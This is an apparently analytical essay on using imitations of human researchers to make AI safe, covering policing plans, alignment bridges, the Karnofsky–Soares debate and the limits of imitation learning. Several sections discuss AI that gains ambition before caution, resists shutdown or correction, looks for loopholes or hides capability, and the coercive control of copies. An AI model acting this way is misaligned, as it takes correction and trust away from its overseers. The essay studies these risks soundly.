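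Policing everyone would require checking reports and enforcing the rules, as well as watching. If each of 7 billion watchers wrongly reported someone once a year, there would be about 19 million false reports a day. If each report took an hour to check, 800,000 copies working around the clock could handle them, a tiny part of the workforce. But someone with legal authority would still have to visit the remaining suspects and shut down their computers. In a country that refused to take part, this would require pressure or force.

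More copies do not remove the danger of war, and they may increase it. The copies would run in data centres, which a rival could bomb even if it had no comparable AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a country could use rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could push its rivals to attack first or threaten to. Their warning concerns AI progress in general, but a rival would have similar reasons to fear the sudden appearance of many human-level hackers. It could not easily confirm that they were copies of careful people, or that their owner would use them only to prevent dangerous AI.

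Dai still worried about the people in charge. Cohen thought that real humans could keep control of 7 billion copies, because the operators would decide what each copy saw, control all the information passing between copies, watch everything they did, and be able to reward and punish them using almost no resources. He called such a system "a dictator's dream" but thought this favoured the plan, since making every copy happy would take only a little computing time. Some copies might experience being imprisoned, but he thought careful design of the training data could prevent this. Dai answered that no society has found a very robust way to maintain power over so many people, and that having to do so could corrupt the values of the humans in control.

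This objection applies even if every copy is faithful. A conscientious police officer might refuse to arrest members of the opposition, and so might a good imitation of her. But an operator who controlled everything the imitation saw could show it forged evidence that the opposition was building a dangerous AI. The imitation would then make the arrests for the same reasons that would have persuaded the officer. A real officer is harder to deceive in this way because she can talk to her neighbours and read newspapers, and she can also resign.

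Chan and colleagues see a related danger in automating important state functions. Rulers have always needed many people's cooperation to seize or keep power, and automation could reduce how many they need. Sharing control of the copies among several governments, with outside auditors who can inspect what the copies are told, would reduce this risk. It would also bring back the slow negotiations that a fast workforce might seem to avoid.

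A peaceful version of the plan would begin with an agreement among laboratories, which Cohen knew he would need. Dai thought this could be extremely harmful, because billions of people might die waiting for benefits that a faster route would have brought, and the institutions needed for global coordination could be dangerous too. He doubted that many governments would accept these risks unless they were convinced that making AI safe is very hard.

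Imitated researchers could help convince others that AI safety is difficult. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* proposes producing evidence of this difficulty as one purpose of research, and a large workforce could test many more safety methods and show how each one fails. This approach would not require hacking or mass surveillance, and it would give rivals less reason to attack, particularly if they could repeat the experiments themselves. If governments then agreed to limit dangerous projects, the copies could do much of the inspection work.

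Cohen guessed that a few dozen people could work out the details of his plan satisfactorily in a year, and offered to lower his confidence if Dai disagreed. Dai disagreed, but he was pessimistic about every approach to AI safety he knew of, did not think this one was especially bad, and thought it might be worth pursuing alongside others.

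## The view that imitation is only a bridge to something better

Cohen's plan is hardest to believe at the stage where billions of copies police the world. Some researchers who like imitation think the copies could skip that stage. The copies would do enough trustworthy alignment research to make the next, more capable system safe, and that system or a later one would protect the world in the long term. Imitation would then be useful only until a successor took over.

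### Wyeth's argument from emulations

The fullest statement of this view is Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a forum post by an AI safety researcher who credits Cohen with the same general direction. Wyeth first argues that an agent can be more capable than a person and still want what that person wants. In what he calls an existence proof, he imagines that someone scans his brain and runs the emulation faster than the original. He says he would not exploit his emulation and that, as the emulation, he would not scheme against his original. Both would want to protect the same family and friends and to prevent the same catastrophes.

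Wyeth is confident that a typical emulation would care "at least a little bit" about its original. He thinks near-perfect alignment is possible for some people but not for everyone. He also suspects that nothing else would work, because he thinks it is very hard to build an agent that is smarter than someone and aligned with her without an emulation of her at its core. If he is right, whatever system imitation leads to would have to be an improved version of the people copied rather than an entirely new kind of mind.

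His main evidence for this last claim is that he has never seen another convincing plan, though many clever people have looked for one. Yudkowsky gave the same kind of argument for his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts. A failed search is only modest evidence in both cases, particularly in a field as young as alignment.

Since nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, Wyeth would train a program to predict a person's actions, using recordings of brain activity to make the predictions easier. He would use increasingly out-of-date recordings as training went on, so that the program had to model the person rather than read off a choice she had already made. He would train the program from scratch because one that began as a large language model might be much smarter than the person, but it would then lose the broad knowledge such models have.

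The existence proof doesn't fully support using imitation as a bridge. A faster copy of a person still thinks the way she does, so the example shows only that alignment can survive a difference in speed. Even then, the alignment may not last, since Wyeth expects an emulation to drift from its original unless it keeps studying her. A more capable successor would probably think differently, and the example doesn't show that alignment can survive that change.

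### The cost in ability

Once an imitation works, more computing power can make it faster. Wyeth thinks this would allow a modest and safe form of superintelligence, but one that would improve more slowly than systems built the usual way, by training a huge model on text and then applying reinforcement learning. Researchers call this kind of loss an alignment tax. Wyeth thinks a constant-factor tax might be tolerable, because sane people would trust their own emulations more than ChatGPT and give them more of the world's computing power. But he guesses that the tax is "more than a constant factor", because human brains are inefficient and not built to improve themselves quickly.

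To see why this matters, suppose a rival's AI does ten times as much research per dollar as an imitation. If the ratio stays at ten, the imitations can keep up by spending ten times as much. But if the rival's AI keeps improving its own design, the ratio might double every six months:

ratio after t years = 10 × 2^(2t)

The gap would be a factor of 40 after one year, 640 after three and 10,240 after five. Multiplying the imitations' budget by ten would offset only about 20 months of that growth. The six-month doubling time is a guess, but if the gap doubles at any steady rate, more money can only delay the imitations falling behind, whereas it could close a gap that stayed fixed.

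Wyeth concludes that the imitations must eventually produce something more capable than themselves without losing their values. He calls this a form of the tiling problem, the question of how an agent can build a successor that keeps its goals and passes them on to its own successors. The problem's urgency depends on whether the world can pause riskier AI research.

During a pause, the imitations could work on alignment at, say, 100 times human speed. If the pause held, they might not need a full solution, since people could keep running the imitations. But Wyeth does not expect a very long pause, because a pause gets harder to enforce as computing power gets cheaper.

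Without a pause, the imitations would have to improve themselves safely and soon, while less careful developers improved their systems too. Wyeth thinks this would be very hard, though it helps to begin with an agent that has the right values. Some kinds of growth look safe to him. For example, an imitation could write software tools that work for reasons it understands, unlike large learned systems that nobody understands. But he doubts that tools would reduce the tax much, so the imitation would also have to become more rational. The plan therefore depends on a theory of how an agent can do that, and in particular how it can trust the reasoning of a more capable version of itself. This theory does not exist yet, and Wyeth's main research is on these questions.

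A commenter asked what would happen if one company used only uploaded people while another built new minds with a working memory of a million items, compared with about seven for a person. Wyeth saw several ways the first company could win. Governments might ban the reckless designs, the emulations might learn to improve themselves with almost no extra effort, or a small team of them might perform a pivotal act. He thought the emulations could work this out. But a ban would amount to a pause, and the bridge was supposed to make a pivotal act unnecessary. That leaves easy and safe self-improvement, which nobody knows how to achieve.

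### Leike's minimal system for alignment research

The idea of using AI of about human ability for this research predates Wyeth's post. In 2022 Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, using the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. He observed that people can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, and that they may be unable to solve alignment completely. He suggested they could aim instead for a system that did good alignment research and helped them align more capable systems.

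Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many more ideas. People could then pick out the good ones, which Leike thought was often easier than coming up with them. The system also would not have to be fully aligned, since it could do useful research without access to the open internet. The main drawback he saw was that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment research. He thought developers would probably automate AI research at around the same time anyway, in which case his plan would not change the pace of AI progress.

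Leike's system need not imitate anyone. He thought existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from people's judgements, might be enough to align it. A faithful imitation of a good alignment researcher would also fit his description, and it would have that researcher's values.

The proposal became a large programme a year later. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured and aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

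Leike left after ten months. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his reasons in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever also quit, and OpenAI then dissolved their team, according to a Bloomberg report that Mobile World Live cited. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, to continue the work.

He still held to the plan in January 2026. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he wrote that "our job is not to align superintelligence directly". In his view, people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thought such a model was close, but warned that automated AI research might leave little time to align superintelligence.

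OpenAI has kept a version of the goal too. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, which could also work on alignment. That is about eight months after July 2027, when the company's 2023 programme was supposed to have solved the core problems. Anthropic has had its Claude models run alignment experiments by themselves. None of these systems is a pure imitation of a person.

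### How the bridge lowers the bar

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that if people could reach an aligned superintelligence by doing all the research themselves, they could also reach it by first building AI that does alignment research at least as well as top experts. He reasons that an aligned superintelligence could do research at that level, so building a weaker system that can do it should be no harder. People who could solve the rest of the problem alone could also solve it with that system's help.

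Carlsmith adds that the AI researchers might succeed where people alone would fail. The case is clearest if they are somewhat better than the best people. If they are only more efficient, he notes, they speed up the work but offer no deeper advantage. Faithful imitations are only more efficient, so they mainly offer the chance to finish in time.

That is still much less than the pivotal act that Yudkowsky's objection requires. Imitations that serve as a bridge only have to produce research that other people can use. They don't have to disable chips, break into a rival's computers or make governments obey.

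His objection still applies. Someone has to prevent the catastrophe, and on the bridge view the successor must do it. The successor is powerful enough, but it is no longer a copy of a trusted person.

### A time limit and a second alignment problem

The imitations would have to work out how to align the successor, build it, and test it before someone else built a dangerous system. In the meantime, they would not protect anyone unless some of them did other work, such as securing computer networks.

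Carlsmith therefore wants restraint even if the automation succeeds. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush the research during an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress rapidly produces more AI progress. Imitations can be less capable under the bridge view than under Cohen's plan, but the bridge view gives no reason to expect more time.

The imitations would also have to align their successor, and even trustworthy imitations could build something untrustworthy. Wyeth writes that an emulation would not want its successors to harm its original, and that any such harm would be an unintended failure. Assuming that the imitations are trustworthy rules out treachery, but not this kind of failure.

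Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A faithful imitation of a human researcher could make the same mistake, because it would copy that flawed judgement.

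Leike points out that today's methods rely on people being able to read and understand what models produce. He says the hard problem, still unsolved, is aligning models whose actions people no longer understand. Imitations would have far more time than people to study a successor's work, but they would not understand it any better in principle. OpenAI, too, admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, while keeping the systems aligned (Fortune, 2026).

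### If the far side needs ideas no person would have

More copies and more speed would not help if aligning a superintelligence required an idea that no human researcher would ever reach. Leike's main argument is that if people can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too, so it doesn't apply to this case.

A commenter on Wyeth's post raised a philosophical version of this worry. People's wishes are often vague and contradictory, and there may be a right way to turn them into definite preferences that a powerful AI could act on, but an emulation of a human might be unable to find it or might not care to try. Wyeth replied that not every emulation has to succeed. If some could find it, or build an AI that would, they would have plenty of time once the acute danger was over. If nobody could ever do either, he thought the situation would be "rather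 intractable" anyway.

The more general reply is that the imitations only need to align a system slightly more capable than themselves, not to have the final idea. That system might then have an idea they could not have had, and use it to align the next one. Carlsmith allows for this in his pessimistic case, where no amount of research at the level of top humans is enough, even with help from intermediate systems that are more capable than people but not superintelligent. The objection is therefore decisive only if some step, perhaps the first, is too large for the systems that have to take it.

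This reply makes success more plausible, but it also adds chances to fail. If each new system had a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw that its makers missed, a chain of ten systems would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such flaw, and a chain of fifty about 40 percent. Taking larger steps would reduce the number of systems but make each one harder for its makers to check.

Carlsmith's fallback is to enhance human researchers, for instance by emulating their brains. He thinks this might improve research and also provide human values by default. But he says that anyone who expects enhanced people to succeed where human-level AI researchers failed needs to explain why. Speed alone doesn't explain it, since those AI researchers would also have been fast. Wyeth suggests a modest way to improve the quality of thought, in which an emulation runs about twenty seconds ahead of a person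 and warns her of a step in her reasoning that she would soon regret. This might make her more careful, but it is less clear that it would give her an idea she could never have had on her own.

If the missing idea is out of reach, the imitations' research could still produce evidence of that, which Carlsmith thinks could persuade people to act. One response he considers is never building superintelligence. The imitations would then have no successor to hand over to, and any part they played in keeping the world safe would have to be permanent.

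## Whether an imitation can do research nobody has done before

Any plan in which imitations solve alignment, or even one step of it, needs them to make discoveries. This may be possible even though the recorded behaviour they copy can't contain a discovery nobody has made. A record of researchers at work contains many discoveries that were new at the time, and a system that learned from it how a researcher gets from a puzzle to an idea might do the same with a new puzzle.

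In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, and Nate Soares of MIRI debated what such a system would have to learn and whether it would still be safe afterwards. Karnofsky works through one imaginary case in his summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), which Soares reviewed.

### Training a model to act as Alice

In a scenario discussed by Karnofsky and Soares, developers train a language model about 1,000 times as large as GPT-3 to predict text. Karnofsky and Soares assume that at some point in this training the model becomes able to stand in for today's top alignment researchers well enough to solve alignment mostly on its own. The developers then use a little reinforcement learning, perhaps ten rounds, to make the model act exactly like one researcher, Alice. The model has to keep acting as she would, even on questions and findings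 unlike any in its training.

Karnofsky chose this case because it is simple and, he thinks, much safer than most of what developers might try. He and Soares agree on what makes an AI dangerous. It has to be powerful enough to disempower humanity and to pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that serve almost any goal, such as gaining resources and avoiding being turned off. It also has to be unreliable at avoiding obviously bad actions, such as releasing a bioweapon. Karnofsky admits he can't neatly define which actions are obviously bad, since developing a poisonous chemical, for example, might be fine in one situation and terrible in another.

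Alice has instrumental subgoals too, as everyone does, but she reliably avoids obviously bad actions. Both men therefore accept that a fully faithful imitation of her would be safe, but they disagree about whether this training would produce one.

Karnofsky said beforehand that if the method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, he would expect some more realistic methods to have a chance too, and humanity might get lucky. If the chance was 10% or less, he thought people would need a major advance, such as much better tools for understanding the inside of a network or a new way of training.

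### Soares's fork

Karnofsky pictures the model as a collection of small pattern-matchers that gain influence when they predict well. Suppose Alice studies neural networks by working out what their individual neurons do. The model first picks up shallow patterns, such as that her favourite colour is blue and that she starts on another neuron when she finishes one. These improve its predictions until Alice does something they don't cover. She may have decoded every neuron in a network and need to work out how they fit together, or she may decide that her whole process needs redesigning. Soares thinks one of two things must then happen.

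The model may learn the habits Alice is using. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, looks for obstacles, and gathers knowledge that will be useful whatever she does next. These habits are instrumental subgoals, and the model can learn them from nearly everyone because they help predict what people do. It would then keep these habits when working beyond its training. It may reflect on its goals until it arrives at strange ones, and start removing obstacles to those.

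Alternatively, the model may never learn these habits, and its moves may only look like Alice's. After the last neuron it might decode the first one again, pick a neuron in an unrelated network, or write pages about its findings without getting any nearer to the next step. This model would be harmless, but it wouldn't advance the research. It could still usefully analyse 1,000 neurons the way people had analysed ten, but Soares doesn't think that kind of work would be enough. If he is right, developers can't make an imitation safe by keeping it shallow without giving up the research they wanted from it.

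A researcher who commented on Karnofsky's post gave a real example of the habit Soares had in mind. After several weeks of trying to prove a mathematical claim, the researcher became convinced that it was false, and had to ask why it had seemed worth proving and how else to get the same benefit. People need this habit when nobody has a reliable route to the answer, as in alignment. But if people ask an AI to work out how to make AI systems accept correction, and the task turns out to be impossible as stated, an AI that always looks for another way to reach its goal will tend to look for loopholes.

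The same commenter gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did. In the commenter's experience, the slow part of research is finding the few correct pieces of a theory among a huge number of possibilities, and replacing the wrong pieces is fairly quick.

### Why caution would come later

The first branch of the fork is dangerous only if the model learns Alice's ambition before her caution. Soares expects this because caution would take far more training to learn. The training text is full of people pursuing instrumental subgoals, but it has far fewer examples that reveal real restraint. Most of Alice's good behaviour would also fit bad motives. Someone in her position who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips would also avoid murdering people for research money, because murder would be a poor way to achieve that goal. A model could therefore attribute the wrong goal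 to Alice and still predict her just as well.

Better planning could reduce a model's log loss far more than better morals would. Suppose that in a million recorded choices, 10,000 depend on planning, and only 10 are choices that a decent person would make differently from a clever villain. Raising the probability of a recorded choice from 50% to 90% reduces the loss on that choice by 0.59, so better planning would reduce the total loss by about 5,900 and better morals by about 5.9. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the stories, laws and arguments in which people discuss right and wrong at length. A model could learn a lot about obviously bad actions from those, even if it never saw Alice face a temptation.

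One commenter suggested that an AI could regularly summarise its plans and ask a language model whether most people would find them obviously dangerous. This might help only an AI that wanted to avoid what people object to, and Soares worries that the AI might not. An AI can notice and correct a slightly wrong planning habit because the habit stops it from gaining knowledge or resources, but slightly wrong caution doesn't set back anything it is trying to do. Caution also gets in the way of almost every goal, so a capable planner benefits from any reading of the rules that lets it go ahead. Frontier research would make this worse by taking the AI into situations its training never covered. For instance, it might have reflected on its aims many times with nobody to correct it, or have found out how to conquer the world.

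Assuming that the imitation is trustworthy means assuming that it has Alice's caution as well as her planning. Soares agrees that such a system would be safe, but he questions whether developers could ever get one this way. He expects them to reach a model that is capable enough to be useful, but not yet cautious enough to be safe, well before they reach a faithful imitation of Alice.

### Why Karnofsky disagrees

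Karnofsky found the argument plausible and had not come across it before, but he thinks it much less likely to be right than Soares does. He suspects that a realistic amount of training could teach an AI not to do egregiously awful things, which is far less demanding than teaching it to share everything people value. He also thinks alignment research may require less than Soares supposes. He can imagine a system that is "dumb in many ways" and hardly reflects on itself, yet does alignment research of any quality. Karnofsky thinks this second point may matter more. If he agreed that the research needs deep reflection, he would expect it to lead the AI into much stranger situations and would be far less confident that its caution would hold.

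Soares uses "reflection" to mean that the AI develops new concepts and starts to think in qualitatively new ways, as people often do during research, not that it rewrites its own code. Whether an imitation can learn this way at all is a separate question. He also points out that societies that did a lot of radically new thinking usually went through big cultural changes along with it.

Soares is about 85% confident in his view, which he traces to a game he has played against himself. One player, arguing his side, describes a way the trained AI could go wrong. The other defends the training by answering that some situation in the data would have corrected that fault. The first player then proposes a subtler fault, or something shallower the AI could have learned from the same data. The defender loses if he has to invent exotic data. Soares's side loses if it has to claim that the AI learned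 unnatural concepts, or if the fault appears so late that the AI could have carried out a pivotal act first. Soares expects his side to win, but he concedes that the players make everything up and would struggle to agree on whose claims were less plausible. He suspected that Karnofsky would find this answer frustrating.

So the 85% rests on one person's trained intuition, which nobody else can check. Karnofsky thought someone who studied the question in more detail might reasonably reach 70%. He wasn't confident that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed, and his own understanding of creative work suggested the opposite. He had also discussed related ideas with several machine learning researchers, including Christiano. He thought they had understood the intuition and rejected it, but he wouldn't have been surprised to learn they hadn't understood it.

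A later reviewer of the exchange thought neither side's case was decisive, but noticed that both of Karnofsky's replies seem to depend on the imitation being inaccurate. An accurate copy of an alignment researcher would reflect, because alignment researchers do, and would take drastic action whenever the researcher would think it right. The reviewer doubted that any imitation could be accurate enough to be useful but still inaccurate enough to be safe. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's unreflective researcher, but less so for a faithful copy of someone whose judgement survives a lot of reflection, although another commenter doubted that people in general are like that. Karnofsky replied that emulations whose values changed after long reflection would be much like future generations of humans, whose values will also change, and he found that much less worrying than misaligned AI.

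One commenter suggested a way to avoid the dilemma. The AI would apply existing insights on a huge scale, for example by decoding millions of neurons, and human researchers would use the results to develop new insights for it to apply. People would do all the work that went beyond the AI's training. This could well speed up alignment research, but new insights would still come only as fast as people could have them.

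### What would change their minds

Karnofsky proposed evidence that should change Soares's view. An AI would have to do very useful alignment research after training much like that of early 2023, when models were trained to predict text and then given some reinforcement learning from people's judgements. The AI should also still be silly in important ways or show little sign of reflecting, and humanity should still be alive. At a minimum, he suggested, an AI should be the main contributor to a paper about as impressive as those near the bottom of a list of alignment research he named. The paper would have to show that the AI could engage seriously with the problem, not just that it had found a trick.

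Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI was fairly often the lead author of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but still produced no alignment research of that kind. Soares doubted that the signal would be clear, because he considers much of what people call alignment work obviously hopeless. Karnofsky acknowledged that if an AI's paper impressed him but not Soares, each would think events had supported his own view. Karnofsky couldn't think of a similar test for the dispute about caution, since Soares expects caution to fail mainly in situations that nobody has yet observed.

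### Whether the planning comes from the imitation

Christiano's judgement about the language models of 2022 also bears on the fork. He thought they solved problems because they imitated people who solve them, rather than imitating people because they were good at solving problems. If this stays true of the most capable models, a model that plans like Alice does so as part of imitating her, and may pick up her restraint too. If instead the model is already a capable planner and imitates Alice because that gets it a good training score, neither its planning nor its aims would come from her.

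There is an argument for expecting the reverse eventually. Describing a human brain takes an enormous amount of information. A general reasoner that understood how evolution and culture shape people could work out much of what a person would do, and might be simpler to describe than the brain. Training that favours simple solutions would then favour the reasoner. But a simple procedure can take a very long time to run, and a network has only limited computation for each prediction. Christiano thought even odds were a sensible starting point.

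This only partly answers Soares, because the model he describes also learns to plan by imitation. It imitates everyone at once, and he fears that it will keep the planning habits without keeping any one person's character. Another commenter doubted that text prediction could produce a frontier researcher at all, but thought that if it did, the model would plausibly also pick up a strong preference for fitting in and following norms.

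### The mathematical results of 2026

Since that exchange, AI has done much research that nobody had done before. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On October 6 OpenAI announced 377 more results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent. Later that month OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how long some logic problems take to solve, is false.

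In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's Claude model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than people have ever written in the language it uses. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof-checking programs.

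These results show that a system that starts out by predicting human text can do more than repeat what people have already thought, though how new its ideas are varies. The most important October result was a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had long expected any such proof to need new concepts, but Quanta Magazine found that the AI had combined well-known ideas in a surprising way, partly using techniques from two number theorists who have since been working to understand the proof. Claude's August result on the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of the primes, seems to go further. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* that the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to provide one. The November proof was a joint effort. According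 to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript from August, shows something close to the habit that Soares considers essential. In it, a Claude sub-agent works on the zeta function for about three and a half hours, after another copy of Claude told it to develop a particular idea. The sub-agent found that this idea led nowhere, then used the same mathematical object in a different way and got a result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. It kept working on its assigned problem throughout, whereas Soares is more worried about an AI that starts to question the assignment itself. That is more likely over months of open-ended work than in one night. The transcript also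 omits the sub-agent's private reasoning, so we can't tell whether it considered anything of the kind.

The results are much weaker evidence about pure imitation, because developers did not train these systems by imitation alone. OpenAI attributed the success of its 2025 mathematical olympiad model to advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and to more computation when answering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's research-level proofs of early 2026 as building on that work. The model that resolved the unit distance problem had no special training in mathematics, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but it was a reasoning model of the same general kind, not an imitation of a mathematician. Claude's training has also included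 reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning could make an enormous difference even if the imitation could already produce every idea it needed. Suppose a proof takes 20 good steps in a row, and a pure imitation finds each one with a probability of 1 in 10. It will complete the proof about once in a hundred billion billion attempts. If further training raises the probability to 9 in 10, about one attempt in eight succeeds. The imitation could catch up without that training if someone could recognise each good step as it appeared, because it would then need only about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. A computer can check whether a step in a proof is valid, but not whether it helps complete the proof. In alignment research, there is mostly no way for a computer to check even whether a step is valid.

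The 2026 results therefore fit two explanations. Imitation may have supplied the ideas and reinforcement learning made them reliable, or reinforcement learning may have produced ways of thinking that no amount of imitation would have. The first explanation would suggest that an imitation of Alice could do her job. If the second is right, a model that could do her job would no longer be an imitation of her.

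Readers of Karnofsky's post questioned how little reinforcement learning his example used. One asked why developers do so much further training if ten rounds are enough, and why they would use reinforcement learning at all when they could train the model on examples of Alice's work. The later reviewer raised the point again after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed how much reinforcement learning could add.

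The results don't meet the test that Karnofsky set for Soares, since they aren't alignment research and came from systems with far more reinforcement learning than he had in mind. They seem to meet the first half of the test he set for himself, because AI now leads work well above the level of an average journal paper. Whether he should move towards Soares's view depends on whether AI has done comparable work in alignment.

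Researchers could test pure imitation more directly by training a base model only on text from before some discovery, giving it the notes of the person who went on to make it, and seeing whether it continued to the same idea or to another one as good. They would have to leave out outcome-based training and repeat the test on several discoveries to rule out luck. A failure would be hard to interpret, since there might be too little older text to learn from. But repeated success would show that a system can learn to make discoveries just by predicting the people who make them.

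## Whether an imitation can match the best experts or only the average

Alice, the researcher in Karnofsky's example, is one of the best in her field, but most recorded behaviour comes from less capable people. A system that learned from everyone and performed like a typical professional might still supply the labour for a huge security review, but it probably couldn't solve alignment. The usefulness ceiling is the limit on what an imitation can achieve because it copies people. That ceiling could be the level of the average person in the data, the level of the best one, or somewhat higher.

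### Learning from a crowd and picking out one member

When many people contribute to the training data, the lowest log loss goes to a system whose probabilities are an average of theirs. If k people contribute equally often in a situation x, the average is

P(a | x) = [ P₁(a | x) + … + Pₖ(a | x) ] / k

where Pᵢ(a | x) is the probability that person i takes action a. Drawing an action from this mixture amounts to choosing one of the people at random and doing what that person would do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that such a system cannot get better results on average than the best person in the group. Its average result is simply the average of everyone's results, which can't be higher than the best of them.

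In practice, the situation often contains clues about who is acting. Suppose one medical writer in a thousand is an expert on some disease, and a certain kind of sentence is ten times as likely to come from one of these experts as from anyone else. At the start of a document, the odds are 999 to 1 against an expert. After three such sentences they are about even, and after five they are about 100 to 1 in favour. So if a prompt opens the way an expert would, the most probable continuation is also an expert's, but if it contains a beginner's mistake, a good predictor will make more mistakes.

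A label, like the ones Cohen wanted to put before each household's entries, is more direct. Researchers have tested labels most thoroughly in chess, where players have Elo ratings. A player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. Maia, a chess program that predicts human moves, originally consisted of nine networks, each for a different skill level from 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) describes its successor, a single network that takes the players' ratings as an input. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents another program, ALLIE, which represents a rating as a blend of a "weak" label for 500 and a "strong" label for 3000. A rating of 2500 is one fifth weak and four fifths strong. Blending lets the network learn what a rating means from games at every level, even if it has seen few at that exact rating.

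A low rating label can also hide what a network has learned. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when given a low rating but found the best move when given a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal numbers. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever the rating, so the network still represented the threats it failed to answer when playing as a beginner. In the lowest rating band, retraining only the last layer raised how often the network chose the best move from 14.4% to 82.8%.

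So a weak performance may reflect which player the network is imitating more than how well it can play. But the retraining used moves that Maia-2 already produced when given its highest rating. The experiment shows that a network playing weakly can be capable of stronger play, but not that it can play better than the best player it can already imitate.

### Why rare expertise is hard to learn

No label or prompt can bring out skill that the network never learned, and expert skill is hard to learn partly because there are few examples of it. ALLIE learned from 91 million games, yet its makers found that it was still limited by the number of human games on the internet, while doubling the size of the network made little difference. Far fewer examples of first-rate alignment research exist. An imitation can learn much of what Alice does from other people, who use the same language and mathematics,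 but only a small part of the data shows what makes her better.

The records also leave out most of the thinking. A chess record contains the moves a player made but not those she considered and rejected. Yudkowsky's complaint that words only trace our thoughts applies especially to experts. *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* (2026) argues that existing "digital twins" of experts reproduce their outward behaviour but often do poorly at tacit interpretation and at keeping their judgements consistent over time.

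Developers can try to reconstruct the reasoning that experts did not record. In *LeAct* (2026), a system works backwards from each expert action to a chain of reasoning that could have led to it, then learns to produce both. In tests on small card and dice games and a cube-stacking task, it did about as well as plain behaviour cloning where the network could memorise the right actions, and better where it could not. This suggests that some unrecorded reasoning can be recovered, at least in small, well-defined tasks, though the reconstruction may differ from the reasoning the expert actually used.

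Training also puts little pressure on a network to learn rare skills, so it will probably learn to imitate an expert's wording long before it learns to imitate the expert's thinking. If a 500-word page by an expert contains one important idea, raising the probability the network gives that idea from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2 lowers its log loss on the page by 3.9. Lowering the loss on every word by just 0.01 reduces the total by more, 5. And if only one page in a thousand contains such an idea, learning to predict these ideas lowers the loss by about 0.004 per page on average, while the small improvement in wording lowers it by 5 on every page.

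Low training loss is therefore weak evidence that an imitation has captured what matters. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) compared AI agents trained to operate a computer by copying the recorded work of different AI systems. The agent that copied DeepSeek-V3.2 performed best, although those records were the hardest to imitate, as measured by training loss. The paper's explanation is that a system is hard to imitate when it offers something the imitator lacks.

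### When the imitator cannot do what the expert does

If an imitation can't copy an expert's successes, the closest match may be to copy the expert's failures. Christiano gives an example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, in which a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can make the pile collapse almost exactly as the person does.

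One way to score the robot is the divergence KL(robot ‖ human), which weights each action by how often the robot takes it. If the robot always fails, it does with probability 1 what the person does with probability 0.05, so

KL(robot ‖ human) = 1 × ln( 1 / 0.05 ) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

If the robot has any chance of stacking the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks them slowly. The robot therefore scores best by failing every time.

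Other measures have the same flaw. A robot that always fails has a 5% chance of matching the person on a given trial, whereas one that always stacks slowly has no chance. A judge who saw a single trial and had to say whether the robot or the person produced it would be right 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails and 100% of the time if it always stacks slowly. The usual log loss corresponds to the opposite direction, KL(human ‖ robot). It gives no guidance, because the robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds and the loss is therefore infinite whatever the robot does.

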